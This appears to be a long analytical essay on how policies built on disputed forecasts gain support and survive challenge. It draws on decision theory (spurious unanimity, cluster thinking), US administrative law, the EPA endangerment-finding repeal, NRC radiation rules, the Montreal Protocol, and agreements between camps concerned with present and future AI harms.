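Two people may support the same design and still give an observer no good reason to adopt it. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) criticises the principle that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, the society should too. Mongin imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer, fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end their country's traditional way of life. Others want it because they expect it to add a little convenience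 without changing that way of life. Everyone wants the bridge, but for conflicting reasons, which Mongin calls *spurious unanimity*.

The same thing could happen with a proposed agency to license AI models. Suppose the agency is friendly to large companies in state A and strict in state B. An AI executive would gain 2 in state A and lose 3 in state B, and gives A a probability of 0.8, so the executive's expected gain is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3, or 1. A campaigner would lose 3 in state A and gain 2 in state B, and gives A a probability of 0.2. The campaigner's expected gain is also 1, so both support the agency. But in either state one of them gains 2 and the other loses 3. If their gains are comparable, as sums of money are, the pair would have a combined expected loss of 1 whatever probability they agreed on.

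For Mongin, the observer has received conflicting reasons and has to judge the bridge on other grounds. He doesn't conclude that the bridge is a bad idea. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, make the same point about two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. They argue only that society can't use this agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

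Dismissing every agreement between people with different beliefs would be too strict. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that an agreement passes if there is some single belief under which everyone would still favour it. Their example is a computer scientist who thinks a start-up has a 90% chance of success and an investor who thinks the chance is 30%. The start-up will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the $1 million invested if it fails. The investor puts up the million in return for half the profit. Both would accept this deal at either probability, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement. The licensing agency fails the test because the executive supports it only if the probability of state A is above 0.6, and the campaigner only if that probability is below 0.4.

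The test is practical because it requires knowing what people stand to gain and lose, but not what they actually believe. It is also lenient, because the shared belief need not be one that anybody holds. Passing the test shows that an agreement could be more than a bet, but it doesn't show that the policy is good.

The conditional AI rule described earlier does well on this test. The worried person and the doubtful person both wanted fewer disasters and lower costs, and disagreed only about the probability. If the trigger works well, the rule has a positive net benefit at either person's estimate. But people could also support a trigger because they expect opposite results from it. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes an amendment whose supporters and opponents all favour requiring a two-thirds majority to decide it, because each side thinks that more than two-thirds of the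 voters agree with it. Similarly, a company might support a safety test because it expects its models to pass, while a campaigner supports it because they expect the models to fail. Winter and Bullock hope that optimists and pessimists will both support a more capable government. That agreement is genuine if both want better information, but if each is counting on controlling the agency later, their support depends on incompatible predictions.

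Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor better off. Cynics support it for the first effect and put up with the second, while sentimentalists do the reverse. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler don't object to agreement under certainty, because tastes, unlike beliefs, can't be mistaken. Their view seems better for judging how well a policy will hold up. Both groups already know what the bridge will do, so new evidence about its effects couldn't prove either of them wrong.

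We may learn little from a verdict without knowing the reasons behind it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) considers two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both think the probability of a certain state is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give Ann 30 in that state and −70 otherwise, and would give Bob −70 in that state and 30 otherwise. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each would do better under the reform at some probability in that range. But their combined payoff from the reform is −40 in either state. A lack of objections is therefore weak support for a policy when people are too uncertain to object.

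Mongin's other case concerns agreement about probabilities. Two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains mostly black balls and a few white ones. Each sees only their own ball. Both report that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would report this only after drawing a white ball, because the other person's ball is probably black. An observer who hears both reports can therefore infer that both drew white, so the total is two and both are wrong. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a related problem, which it calls *complementary ignorance*. An official who consults two experts with different information should ask what each has seen as well as what each has concluded.

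### Sequence and cluster thinking

Karnofsky, who later made the case for if-then commitments, described two ways of weighing several considerations in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, written in 2014 for readers of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Sequence thinking* means putting everything into one model, making a best guess at each step, and accepting the conclusion that follows. *Cluster thinking* means looking at the decision from several perspectives and giving more weight to the robust ones, those whose conclusions probably wouldn't change with more information. A perspective that isn't robust gets little weight, however large the benefit it suggests.

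Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to improve the odds of space colonisation. In the sequence version, the thinker estimates the value of colonisation, then reduces it by 95% because the calculation is speculative, by 75% because of doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer the vaccines, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccine charity have a better record. Only 1/8,000 of the original estimate remains, but that estimate was so large that space colonisation still wins. In the cluster version, the same calculation is one uncertain point in favour of space colonisation, and the vaccines win because more of the reliable considerations favour them.

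One argument for cluster thinking is that one bad estimate can ruin a conclusion that depends on several. Karnofsky cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Hanson gives ten propositions and considers each 50% to 80% likely. If one of them actually had a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson had overlooked an equally unlikely condition, his overall estimate would be worthless. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let the most extreme one dominate. A person who knows they are drunk should also distrust a clever argument for jumping off something high, even if they can't find the flaw.

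Cluster thinking protects a government against Pascal's wager, but Karnofsky acknowledges that it could also lead the government to ignore a correct warning that nobody has worked out in detail yet. Sequence thinking is easier to explain and criticise, and it produces ideas that contradict conventional wisdom. Karnofsky at first resisted some arguments about global catastrophic risks as naive chains of logic, but later found that they were better researched than they had appeared. He recommends sequence thinking for generating and examining ideas, and cluster thinking for the final choice between options.

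That is sensible advice for a policy based on a disputed forecast. The break-even calculation is sequence thinking, and it shows very clearly which number the decision depends on. If that number is a guess, the result should be weighed alongside other considerations, such as how similar rules have worked and whether the government could reverse the policy. A supporter who wants the calculation to count for more has to make the guess more reliable, because a larger *H* won't persuade a cluster thinker.

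### Many weak arguments or one strong one

Cluster thinking is closely related to the view that many weak arguments can be more trustworthy than one strong argument. Suppose someone thinks a policy has a one-in-ten chance of being worthwhile, then learns of six considerations in its favour, each twice as likely to turn up if the policy is worthwhile as if it isn't. If the six are independent, they multiply the odds by 2⁶, or 64, and the probability rises to about 88%. A single argument strong enough to multiply the odds by 64 would raise the probability by the same amount, but if that argument proved worthless, the probability would fall back to 10%, whereas losing one of the six would lower it only to about 78%.

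This depends on the considerations being independent, and they rarely are. An investor might be impressed that an industry is growing, that colleagues are enthusiastic about it, and that talented people are joining it, when all three are effects of the same bubble. If the six considerations above were really one consideration repeated, the probability would rise only from 10% to 18%.

Selection is a bigger problem in politics. Suppose 60 considerations bear on a policy, and a third of them would appear to favour it even if it were bad. An official who has to defend a bad policy can then expect to find about 20 arguments for it and publish the best six. The public learns almost nothing from the list, because the official could have produced one whether the policy was good or bad. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A person whose friends all worry about AI will hear many arguments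 for restricting it and few against, while someone surrounded by AI developers will hear the opposite.

People who prefer one strong argument say that it is harder to produce on demand than several weaker ones and easier for an opponent to check. A long list or a table of pros and cons also doesn't show which reasons are alternatives and which are necessary premises. A modest objection to one of five alternatives barely matters, but the same objection to one of five necessary premises damages the whole argument. However, a single strong argument about a messy subject is often weaker than it looks, because it leaves out whatever doesn't fit.

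Weak arguments are most useful when the conclusion can't influence how they are collected. Before looking at the evidence, someone can write down what they would expect to see if the policy were worthwhile, and then check. They can also ask opponents for their arguments. The strength of the case then depends on how the favourable arguments compare with the unfavourable ones, and on how many separate sources they come from.

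### When supporters change their reasons

Suppose lawmakers ban the publication of model weights because of biological weapons, then read the trial that casts doubt on that risk and announce that the rule is really needed to prevent hacking. Opponents will accuse them of rationalising. Lewis gives a general reason for suspicion in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. In Lewis's example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. This is unlikely, because what is best by one standard is rarely best by another, even when the two are correlated. A fast serve helps in tennis, for example, but the fastest servers are not the best players.

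Lewis's argument applies most strongly to claims that something is best. If Oliver said only that the opera does some good for human welfare, there would be little to explain. A coincidence is also less surprising when there are few options. A legislature voting on whether to keep a rule has only two options, so it isn't strange if concerns about hacking and about biological weapons are both reasons to keep it. It would be stranger if the exact list of models chosen for their knowledge of biology turned out to be the ideal list for guarding against hacking.

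An observer should be more suspicious of a change of reason when honest people would rarely make the same change. Suppose the observer thinks the lawmakers are equally likely to be rationalising or learning. Suppose also that lawmakers who are rationalising would find a new reason 90% of the time, while those who are learning would find a good one 30% of the time and otherwise repeal the rule. After hearing the new reason, the observer should put the chance of rationalisation at 75%. But if the lawmakers had already mentioned hacking when they passed the rule, honest and dishonest lawmakers would be equally likely to cite it later, so hearing it would tell the observer nothing about their motives.

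Karnofsky suspects that cluster thinkers who hold a view for many reasons often give only one when asked, and sometimes an unconvincing one, because they find it hard to describe everything they are weighing. If that reason fails and they offer another, they may look evasive even though their thinking hasn't changed. This is a good argument for writing down all the important reasons for a policy at the start, and roughly how much each one matters.

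A clearer sign of learning is that other things change along with the reason. Lewis suspects rationalisation when somebody accepts an important new consideration but keeps doing exactly what they did before, with new arguments for it. Lawmakers whose concern had really shifted from biology to hacking would probably want to test models for different abilities, consult different experts and reconsider which models to cover. They might also admit that the case for the rule is weaker than before. If they change only the preamble and remain as confident as ever, they are probably defending a decision they had already made.

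Lewis also suggests comparing groups. If people who worked for the opera before they thought about human welfare are much more likely to recommend the opera than people who thought about welfare first, at least one group is biased. A researcher could make the same comparison between people who supported AI licensing before they studied hacking and people who studied hacking first. But people who know a subject well may support a policy because they understand it better. Lewis proposes checking whether their judgements on related questions have turned out to be right.

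None of these tests can show that the new reason is wrong. Lewis stresses that Oliver could be biased and still be right about the opera, though Eleanor should discount a one-sided selection of arguments. London's sewers were worth keeping after the foul-air theory failed, whatever their backers' motives for defending them. The observer still has to work out *p*, *e* and *H* for the new reason. The same tests apply to opponents of a policy. Someone who first opposed limits on AI because the models were harmless, and now opposes them because dangerous models are too widespread to control, may have learned something or may simply dislike limits. It would help to know whether that person ever said, while the models were still harmless, what evidence would justify a limit.

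## Whether rules fall when their stated reason is attacked

A politician can give a new reason for a policy at any time, but an American regulatory agency has less freedom because a court reviewing its rule considers only the reasons the agency gave when it acted.

### How courts treat an agency's reasons

This principle comes from two Supreme Court rulings in one dispute, *SEC v. Chenery*. The managers of a utility holding company bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering a plan to reorganise the company. The Commission refused to let them exchange this stock for shares in the new company, as other stockholders could. It found no fraud, but it believed that earlier court decisions about the duties of trustees ruled out the exchange. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that they did not. The Commission's lawyers argued that its experience with reorganisations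 also justified the refusal, but the Court wouldn't consider this because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the decision. The Commission then reached the same decision again, citing its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

An agency also has to give adequate reasons for repealing a rule. In 1977 the federal government ordered carmakers to begin fitting either airbags or automatic seat belts within a few years. By 1981, under a new president, the highway safety agency had learned that carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and that owners could permanently detach most of these belts. It rescinded the requirement, saying it could no longer count on much improvement in safety. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the agency should have considered requiring airbags.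 Five of the nine justices also thought the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly.

The rule relied on the assumption that people would leave the belts connected, and the agency had found a real weakness in it. But airbags didn't depend on that assumption. Under *State Farm*, an American agency that wants to repeal a rule because one way of complying with it looks doubtful must first consider the obvious alternatives that the rule already allows.

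The Court also said that an agency can't justify a repeal just by citing "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain why the uncertain evidence leads to its decision. The same applies to an agency that wants to regulate, but judges defer to it a good deal. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, decided the same month, the Court upheld the nuclear regulator's assumption that permanently stored waste would release no radiation. It said that courts should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A disputed forecast can therefore support a rule in court if the agency admits the dispute and explains its choice.

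A rule that Congress writes into a statute is much harder to attack through its stated reason than one that an agency adopts. Congress doesn't have to give reasons for a statute, and courts generally uphold economic regulation if they can think of a rational basis for it. In *Chastleton v. Sinclair* (1924), which concerned rent control in Washington after the First World War, the Supreme Court held that a law justified only by an emergency may lapse when the emergency ends, but courts seldom use this exception.

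### When a second reason protects a rule

If an agency gives two reasons for a rule and a court rejects one, the court may still uphold the rule on the other, as long as the agency would have acted on that reason alone. In 1987 the Federal Communications Commission abolished the fairness doctrine, which had required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present opposing views. The Commission argued that the doctrine violated the Constitution and no longer served the public interest. In *Syracuse Peace Council v. FCC* (1989), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Commission's decision without settling the constitutional question. The court was convinced that the Commission would have abolished the doctrine on public-interest grounds alone.

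The energy regulator did worse in *National Fuel Gas Supply v. FERC* (2006). It had extended its limits on dealings between gas pipelines and their affiliated companies, arguing that pipelines could in theory favour their affiliates and that there was evidence they had done so. The D.C. Circuit found no such evidence in the record. The theoretical danger alone might have been enough, but the regulator had relied on both reasons together, so the court struck down the new limits as they applied to pipelines. To justify them again on theory alone, the regulator would have to explain why a danger with no record of abuse called for such costly precautions.

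The difference between these cases resembles the earlier one between alternatives and necessary premises, but here the agency has some choice about which kind its reasons are. A court can treat the reasons as alternatives if the agency explains why each would be sufficient, but an opponent needs to defeat only one if the agency presents them as a combined argument. Agencies know this and often include a routine statement that their reasons are independent, which doesn't help when the reasons share a flaw.

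A rule may stay in force for a time even when no valid reason for it remains. A court can send it back to the agency for a better explanation without cancelling it if the agency seems likely to fix the fault and cancelling the rule would cause serious disruption.

A second reason also fails if the statute doesn't allow the agency to consider it, as happened when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first refused to regulate greenhouse gases from cars.

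### The endangerment finding

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that, in its judgement, contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 2003 the agency turned down a petition to regulate greenhouse gases. It argued that the Act gave it no authority over climate change, and that even if it did, regulation would be unwise while the science was still developing. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), as Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) describe in *Eliminating the Foundation*. The second failed because the Act made the decision at this stage a purely scientific one, and the EPA had relied on policy considerations.

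The EPA answered the scientific question in December 2009 with its *endangerment finding*, which concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that vehicle emissions contribute to the danger. The agency issued the first vehicle standards in 2010, then revised and tightened them several times.

These standards had several practical justifications. When the EPA tightened the ones for cars in 2024, it estimated that drivers would save $62 billion a year on fuel, maintenance and repairs, and that cleaner air would bring health benefits of $13 billion a year. Someone who rejected climate science could have supported the standards for those reasons. But under the Act, the EPA could set the standards only if it found that greenhouse gases were dangerous. It couldn't limit them just to save drivers money, so all the federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles depended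 legally on the 2009 finding.

In August 2025, under President Trump, the EPA proposed to rescind the finding on both legal and scientific grounds. For the scientific grounds, it relied on a report from the Climate Working Group, five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited to criticise the conventional account of climate change. Two environmental groups sued over how the Department had set up and used the group. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, a federal court declared on 30 January 2026 that the Department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, open records and a fair balance of views.

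The EPA's final decision, published less than three weeks later, dropped the scientific argument. The agency rescinded the finding on legal grounds and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles along with it. The ruling against the Climate Working Group may have encouraged the EPA to leave the science out, but a legal argument also gave opponents of climate regulation a clear advantage. If the EPA had repealed the finding because the evidence was too uncertain, a later administration could have reviewed the evidence and restored it. But only Congress can restore it if the Supreme Court agrees that the Act gives the agency no authority.

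The EPA's main legal argument has three parts, which it calls "separate and independent":

- The Act covers only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure, not through the global climate.
- Emissions from new American vehicles contribute too little to climate change to count.
- The agency should have considered the cost and effectiveness of regulation before it made the finding, and since regulation is costly and futile, it can't make one.

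It adds that Congress would have had to grant such a large power more clearly, and that the standards' futility would justify repealing them even if the EPA had that power.

The repeal itself therefore has several justifications, and a court could uphold it on a single valid ground. It is less clear how much the list protects the repeal, because several of the arguments depend on the claim that cutting emissions from American vehicles would make no meaningful difference to the climate. As Kranz and colleagues point out, that is a scientific conclusion, although the EPA says it has dropped its scientific rationale. In a 2007 case, the Supreme Court wrote that American vehicle emissions "make a meaningful contribution to greenhouse gas concentrations" and rejected the argument about global pollution. If the justices follow that decision, the EPA could lose most of its grounds at once.

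The Supreme Court may not follow its 2007 ruling that EPA could regulate climate pollution. Nilsen (2026), in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate pollution*, notes that all five justices in the majority have left the Court, while three of the four dissenters remain and three more conservatives have joined them. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor who worked on climate policy in the Obama White House, told Nilsen that the administration was "doing math" and hoped for five votes. The endangerment finding may fall because the Court's membership has changed, without anyone refuting its science.

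Industry didn't lead the effort to overturn the finding either. According to Nilsen, major groups including the American Petroleum Institute did not fight to overturn it, because without it they might face differing state laws and many nuisance lawsuits. An association of electric transport companies went to court to keep the finding in place.

The lawsuits have moved slowly. Health and environmental groups sued on the day the EPA published the repeal, and 24 states sued in March. In April both groups of opponents asked the EPA to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on technical analyses done after the public comment period. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* describes a motion to postpone the main court arguments while the agency considered those requests. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), published on Watts Up With That?, a website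 hostile to the finding, complains that the court still had no schedule for those arguments in mid-August. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that on 5 October the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young people pursue their challenge. The standards are gone for now, but the courts have yet to decide whether the EPA was entitled to remove them.

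### Radiation without a safe dose

A different kind of attack is under way on the rules that protect workers and the public from radiation. These rules rely on the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is. If *d* is the dose and *k* is a constant, then

added risk = *k* × *d*.

American regulators measure dose in rem. People in the United States receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources, and the legal limit for radiation workers is 5 rem a year on top of that. With *k* at about 5 in 10,000 per rem, an extra 1 rem would raise a worker's risk of fatal cancer by about 0.05 percentage points.

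The model has always been hard to test at low doses. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, and under the model the extra rem would raise a worker's risk to 20.05%. A simple comparison of exposed and unexposed people would need roughly ten million in each group to have a good chance of detecting that increase, so researchers extrapolate from higher doses, such as those that atomic bomb survivors received. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the model for its 1991 rules, it acknowledged this uncertainty and presented the choice as a matter of policy, given that there was no convincing evidence for a threshold.

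If there is no safe dose, it makes sense to reduce doses that are already below the limit. The NRC therefore requires plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This duty depends on the model more directly than the limits do. If doses below some threshold were harmless, there would be no reason to reduce them further, but a limit could still be useful.

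In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, asserting that they "lack sound scientific basis". He told the agency to consider fixed limits based on a dose below which no harm occurs. The order was meant to speed up reactor construction, as part of a plan to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050.

The NRC published its proposed rule on 15 July 2026. It kept the model, on the grounds that no alternative has enough scientific support and is ready for regulators to use. It also rejected the fixed limits. A 2020 analysis concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem. A limit below that threshold would have been much stricter than the present limit of 5 rem a year, and the order was not meant to achieve that. Large studies of radiation workers have found that the risk of some cancers rises in proportion to cumulative dose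 even at low levels, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

The NRC proposed to drop ALARA anyway. It argued that the duty had turned into an expectation that plants would make every available reduction, however small, "without a reasonable stopping point", and that inspectors could enforce such a vague standard inconsistently. The proposal would replace ALARA with a *graded approach*, in which specific precautions begin at specific doses. For example, employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor the individual doses of those who might receive more than 0.5 rem. Between these levels and the limit, employers could decline to reduce a dose further if doing so cost too much. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reports that the NRC gives $5,200 per rem avoided for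 one person as an example of a reasonable ceiling on spending.

That ceiling makes sense only if the linear model is roughly right. At a risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem, $5,200 per rem comes to about $10 million for each death avoided, close to the value American agencies usually place on preventing one. If low doses were harmless, the right ceiling for them would be zero. The proposal therefore removes the duty people associate with the model but still relies on the model to determine how much protection is worth paying for.

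The change is hard to credit to new evidence, because the NRC's view of the science barely changed between 2021 and 2026, while the president's order was new. In 2015, three petitions asked the agency to abandon the model and ALARA, partly because of the cost. The NRC refused in 2021, explaining that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. In its 2026 proposal, the agency says this description is still true, but that it now recognises problems with how ALARA works in practice and that the president's order is an opportunity to correct them.

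The complaint about ALARA may still be right. The American Nuclear Society, which represents nuclear professionals, says the practice has drifted from balancing costs and benefits towards simply minimising doses. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that people have consistently misinterpreted the principle, though he supports it at its core. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical or practical basis for the change. The NRC expects it to save the industry $9.5 million a year and state and federal regulators less than $1 million, which Bahadori called "quite small" next to the industry's operating costs. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at existing large reactors but thinks clearer rules could help companies designing new ones move faster, according to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear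 power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

The NRC (2026) emphasised in a press release that the dose limits would not change. This is true of the main limits for workers and the public, but the proposal adds exceptions. Workers could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed below it, and a plant could apply for a higher limit for the public. The proposal would also raise the limit for radioactive releases into the environment from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. The NRC estimates that this would increase the risk of fatal cancer over 70 years of exposure from 0.04 to 0.09 cases per 100 people. The linear model gives the same figures. For the current limit, 70 years at 0.01 rem is 0.7 rem, and multiplying by 5 in 10,000 per rem gives 0.035 cases per 100 people.

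None of this is final yet. The president's order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rules, as the NRC (2026) noted when it proposed a related rule. By 1 September the planned date for the radiation rule had slipped to 17 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

If the NRC adopts the rule and someone sues, keeping the model will probably help the agency. An agency that changes its policy doesn't have to prove that the new one is better, but the Supreme Court expects a more detailed explanation if the agency contradicts its own earlier findings of fact. By keeping the model, the NRC has avoided contradicting its findings about cancer. It has also explained that it isn't just clarifying what ALARA means because it thinks the old habits would return. In *State Farm*, the highway safety agency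 failed to consider that kind of alternative. The NRC's case is weakest in its evidence for those habits and their cost, especially because it defended the same duty in 2021.

### Ozone forecasts and the Montreal Protocol

Scientists revised the forecasts behind the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, far more than anyone has revised the linear model. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart. The chlorine they release destroys ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The US National Academy of Sciences then made several estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if emissions stayed roughly constant.

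| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
| --- | --- |
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2% to 20% |
| 1979 | About 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

The estimates changed mainly because chemists had measured more accurately how fast the relevant reactions occur. The mechanism that Molina and Rowland proposed stayed the same, but the forecast more than doubled and then fell by at least three-quarters.

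The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, and the ban stayed in force when estimates of ozone loss fell. In 1980 the EPA announced that it was considering limits on other uses, but it took no action under the next administration, and the chemical company DuPont cut back its search for substitutes. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the lower estimates and how much to the election of a president who opposed regulation. In either case, the lower estimates hurt the prospects of new rules more than they hurt the existing ban.

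Then the forecasts proved wrong in the other direction. In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this. Researchers offered several explanations, including chlorine from CFCs, shifting winds and the solar cycle. The models had left out the ice crystals in very cold polar clouds, which provide surfaces where chlorine turns into forms that destroy ozone quickly.

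Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists agreed on what was causing the ozone hole. When 24 countries and the European Community signed it on 16 September 1987, research aircraft were still taking measurements inside the hole. The treaty required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. The first results from the aircraft, announced two weeks later, strongly implicated chlorine. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had not based the treaty on the hole, because they couldn't yet explain it. They relied on models of what would happen if emissions kept growing, which predicted much larger ozone losses than the Academy's 1984 figure. Others think the hole made everyone readier to sign, whatever the official arguments were.

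The stakes help explain why the changing estimates mattered so little to the American government. An EPA analysis put the cost of the treaty to the United States at $21 billion and the benefits at about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mainly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. At those figures, the treaty would be worth its cost if the forecast had more than about a 0.6% chance of being right, or about 6% if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold.

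American producers also had reasons to accept it. A lawsuit had forced the EPA to set a timetable for deciding on further rules, and companies feared domestic limits that wouldn't apply to foreign competitors. Their main lobbying group endorsed international limits in 1986. DuPont said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

The treaty also required governments to review the science at least every four years, and a large enough majority could tighten the controls on substances already covered without negotiating a new treaty. In March 1988 a panel of scientists concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole and that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere too. DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought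 the date forward to 1996. The treaty worked much as supporters of conditional rules would hope, except that nobody had specified in advance which findings would trigger tighter controls.

### What decided the outcomes

Scientific evidence affected the ozone treaty most clearly after governments had signed it, when findings in 1988 persuaded them to replace a 50% cut with a phase-out. It affected the two American rules much less. The NRC reached opposite conclusions about ALARA in 2021 and 2026 while holding nearly the same view of the science, and the EPA repealed the vehicle standards without defending its own scientific criticisms. The case against each rule began with the claim that the science was unsound and ended with a different argument. Agencies have a legal incentive to make this switch, because courts require an agency that disputes a large body of evidence to answer it point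 by point.

The law affected how many rules opponents could remove at once. By rescinding one finding, the EPA could repeal all the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and similar findings for power plants and oil wells can now be challenged with the same arguments. The radiation rules were harder to remove together because the dose limits and ALARA are separate requirements. Both rely on the linear model, but the NRC could abandon one and keep the other. The Montreal Protocol made it easy to strengthen controls as the evidence came in, and by 1990 the largest producers had less reason to resist.

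The two American reversals began with a change of president. Companies had less influence than one might expect, since the oil industry's main lobby did not campaign for the repeal and the nuclear industry stands to save only about $10 million a year directly. Companies mattered more in the ozone case, where a president who generally disliked regulation signed a treaty that the main producers had come to accept. Whether additional reasons would have protected the American rules politically is a separate question from whether they would have done so in court.

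Three cases can't show how often rules fall when their stated reason is attacked. These three are famous because the disputes were large and long, and two of them are unfinished. In each case, the science, the law and the politics were changing at the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. A different selection could give a different impression. In 1977, after a study found bladder tumours in rats that had eaten the sweetener saccharin, American regulators proposed to ban it. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label. Researchers later found that the tumours came from a process in rats that doesn't occur in people. In 2000 a federal health programme removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress repealed the label later that year. This rule did fall after its stated reason was refuted, although manufacturers and people on diets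 had wanted it gone all along. To estimate how often evidence decides whether a rule survives, a researcher would have to choose a sample of rules without knowing how they ended, and include those that officials quietly kept or dropped.

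## Whether several reasons win and keep political support

Courts judge an American agency's rule by the reasons the agency gave for it, but legislators can pass a bill without agreeing on any reason for it.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing why

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls this kind of result an *incompletely theorized agreement*. People may want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because the species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can support the same law without settling which reason is right. This differs from spurious unanimity because they all want the species to survive.

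In some such agreements, legislators accept a general principle and leave open what it requires, as when they tell an agency that its rules must be "feasible" or "reasonable". Sunstein is more interested in agreement on specific results. Two people can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and agree that a driver broke it, without sharing a theory of criminal punishment.

The US Sentencing Commission reached a specific agreement of this kind when it wrote guidelines for judges. Some people urged it to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but its seven members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in sentences to crime rates. The commission gave up on both theories and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had imposed in the past. Sunstein points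 out that this approach may have built ignorance or prejudice into the guidelines.

Sunstein gives two reasons to expect these agreements to last. People who lose can accept the result more easily when nobody has rejected their deepest beliefs: "They lose a decision, but not the world." The agreements can also adapt to new facts because they aren't tied to a complete theory. But Sunstein is mainly defending how judges work. Judges have to decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues who disagree, and they lack an elected politician's authority to impose a theory. Sunstein notes that legislators are free to argue from first principles, and opponents of a bill will often make them do so.

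### Present and future harms from AI

Some researchers in AI policy want to use incompletely theorized agreements to unite people who worry mainly about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and surveillance, with people who worry mainly about much more capable systems that may come later. The researchers would use such an agreement only when the underlying disagreement looks impossible to resolve soon and both groups face a practical problem that can't wait.

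They suggest several places to start. Both groups could support measures against AI-generated disinformation, because a society that can't tell what is true will handle present and future dangers badly. Both might also want scientists to think harder before publishing research that others could misuse, one group because it fears criminals and the other because it fears where open development will eventually lead.

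The researchers argue that a united group of experts has more influence than a divided one. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals, and their work helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarreled publicly in 2003, which may have reduced their political influence. These examples are suggestive, but examples like them are easy to select and don't show how often unity makes the difference.

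The proposal's supporters acknowledge its limits. The parties may not know where their agreement ends until a new question divides them. They may settle on one policy too early, when further discussion would have led both groups to prefer another. They may also agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and hides the disagreement. The researchers therefore recommend agreeing on specific measures, and regard even those agreements as temporary.

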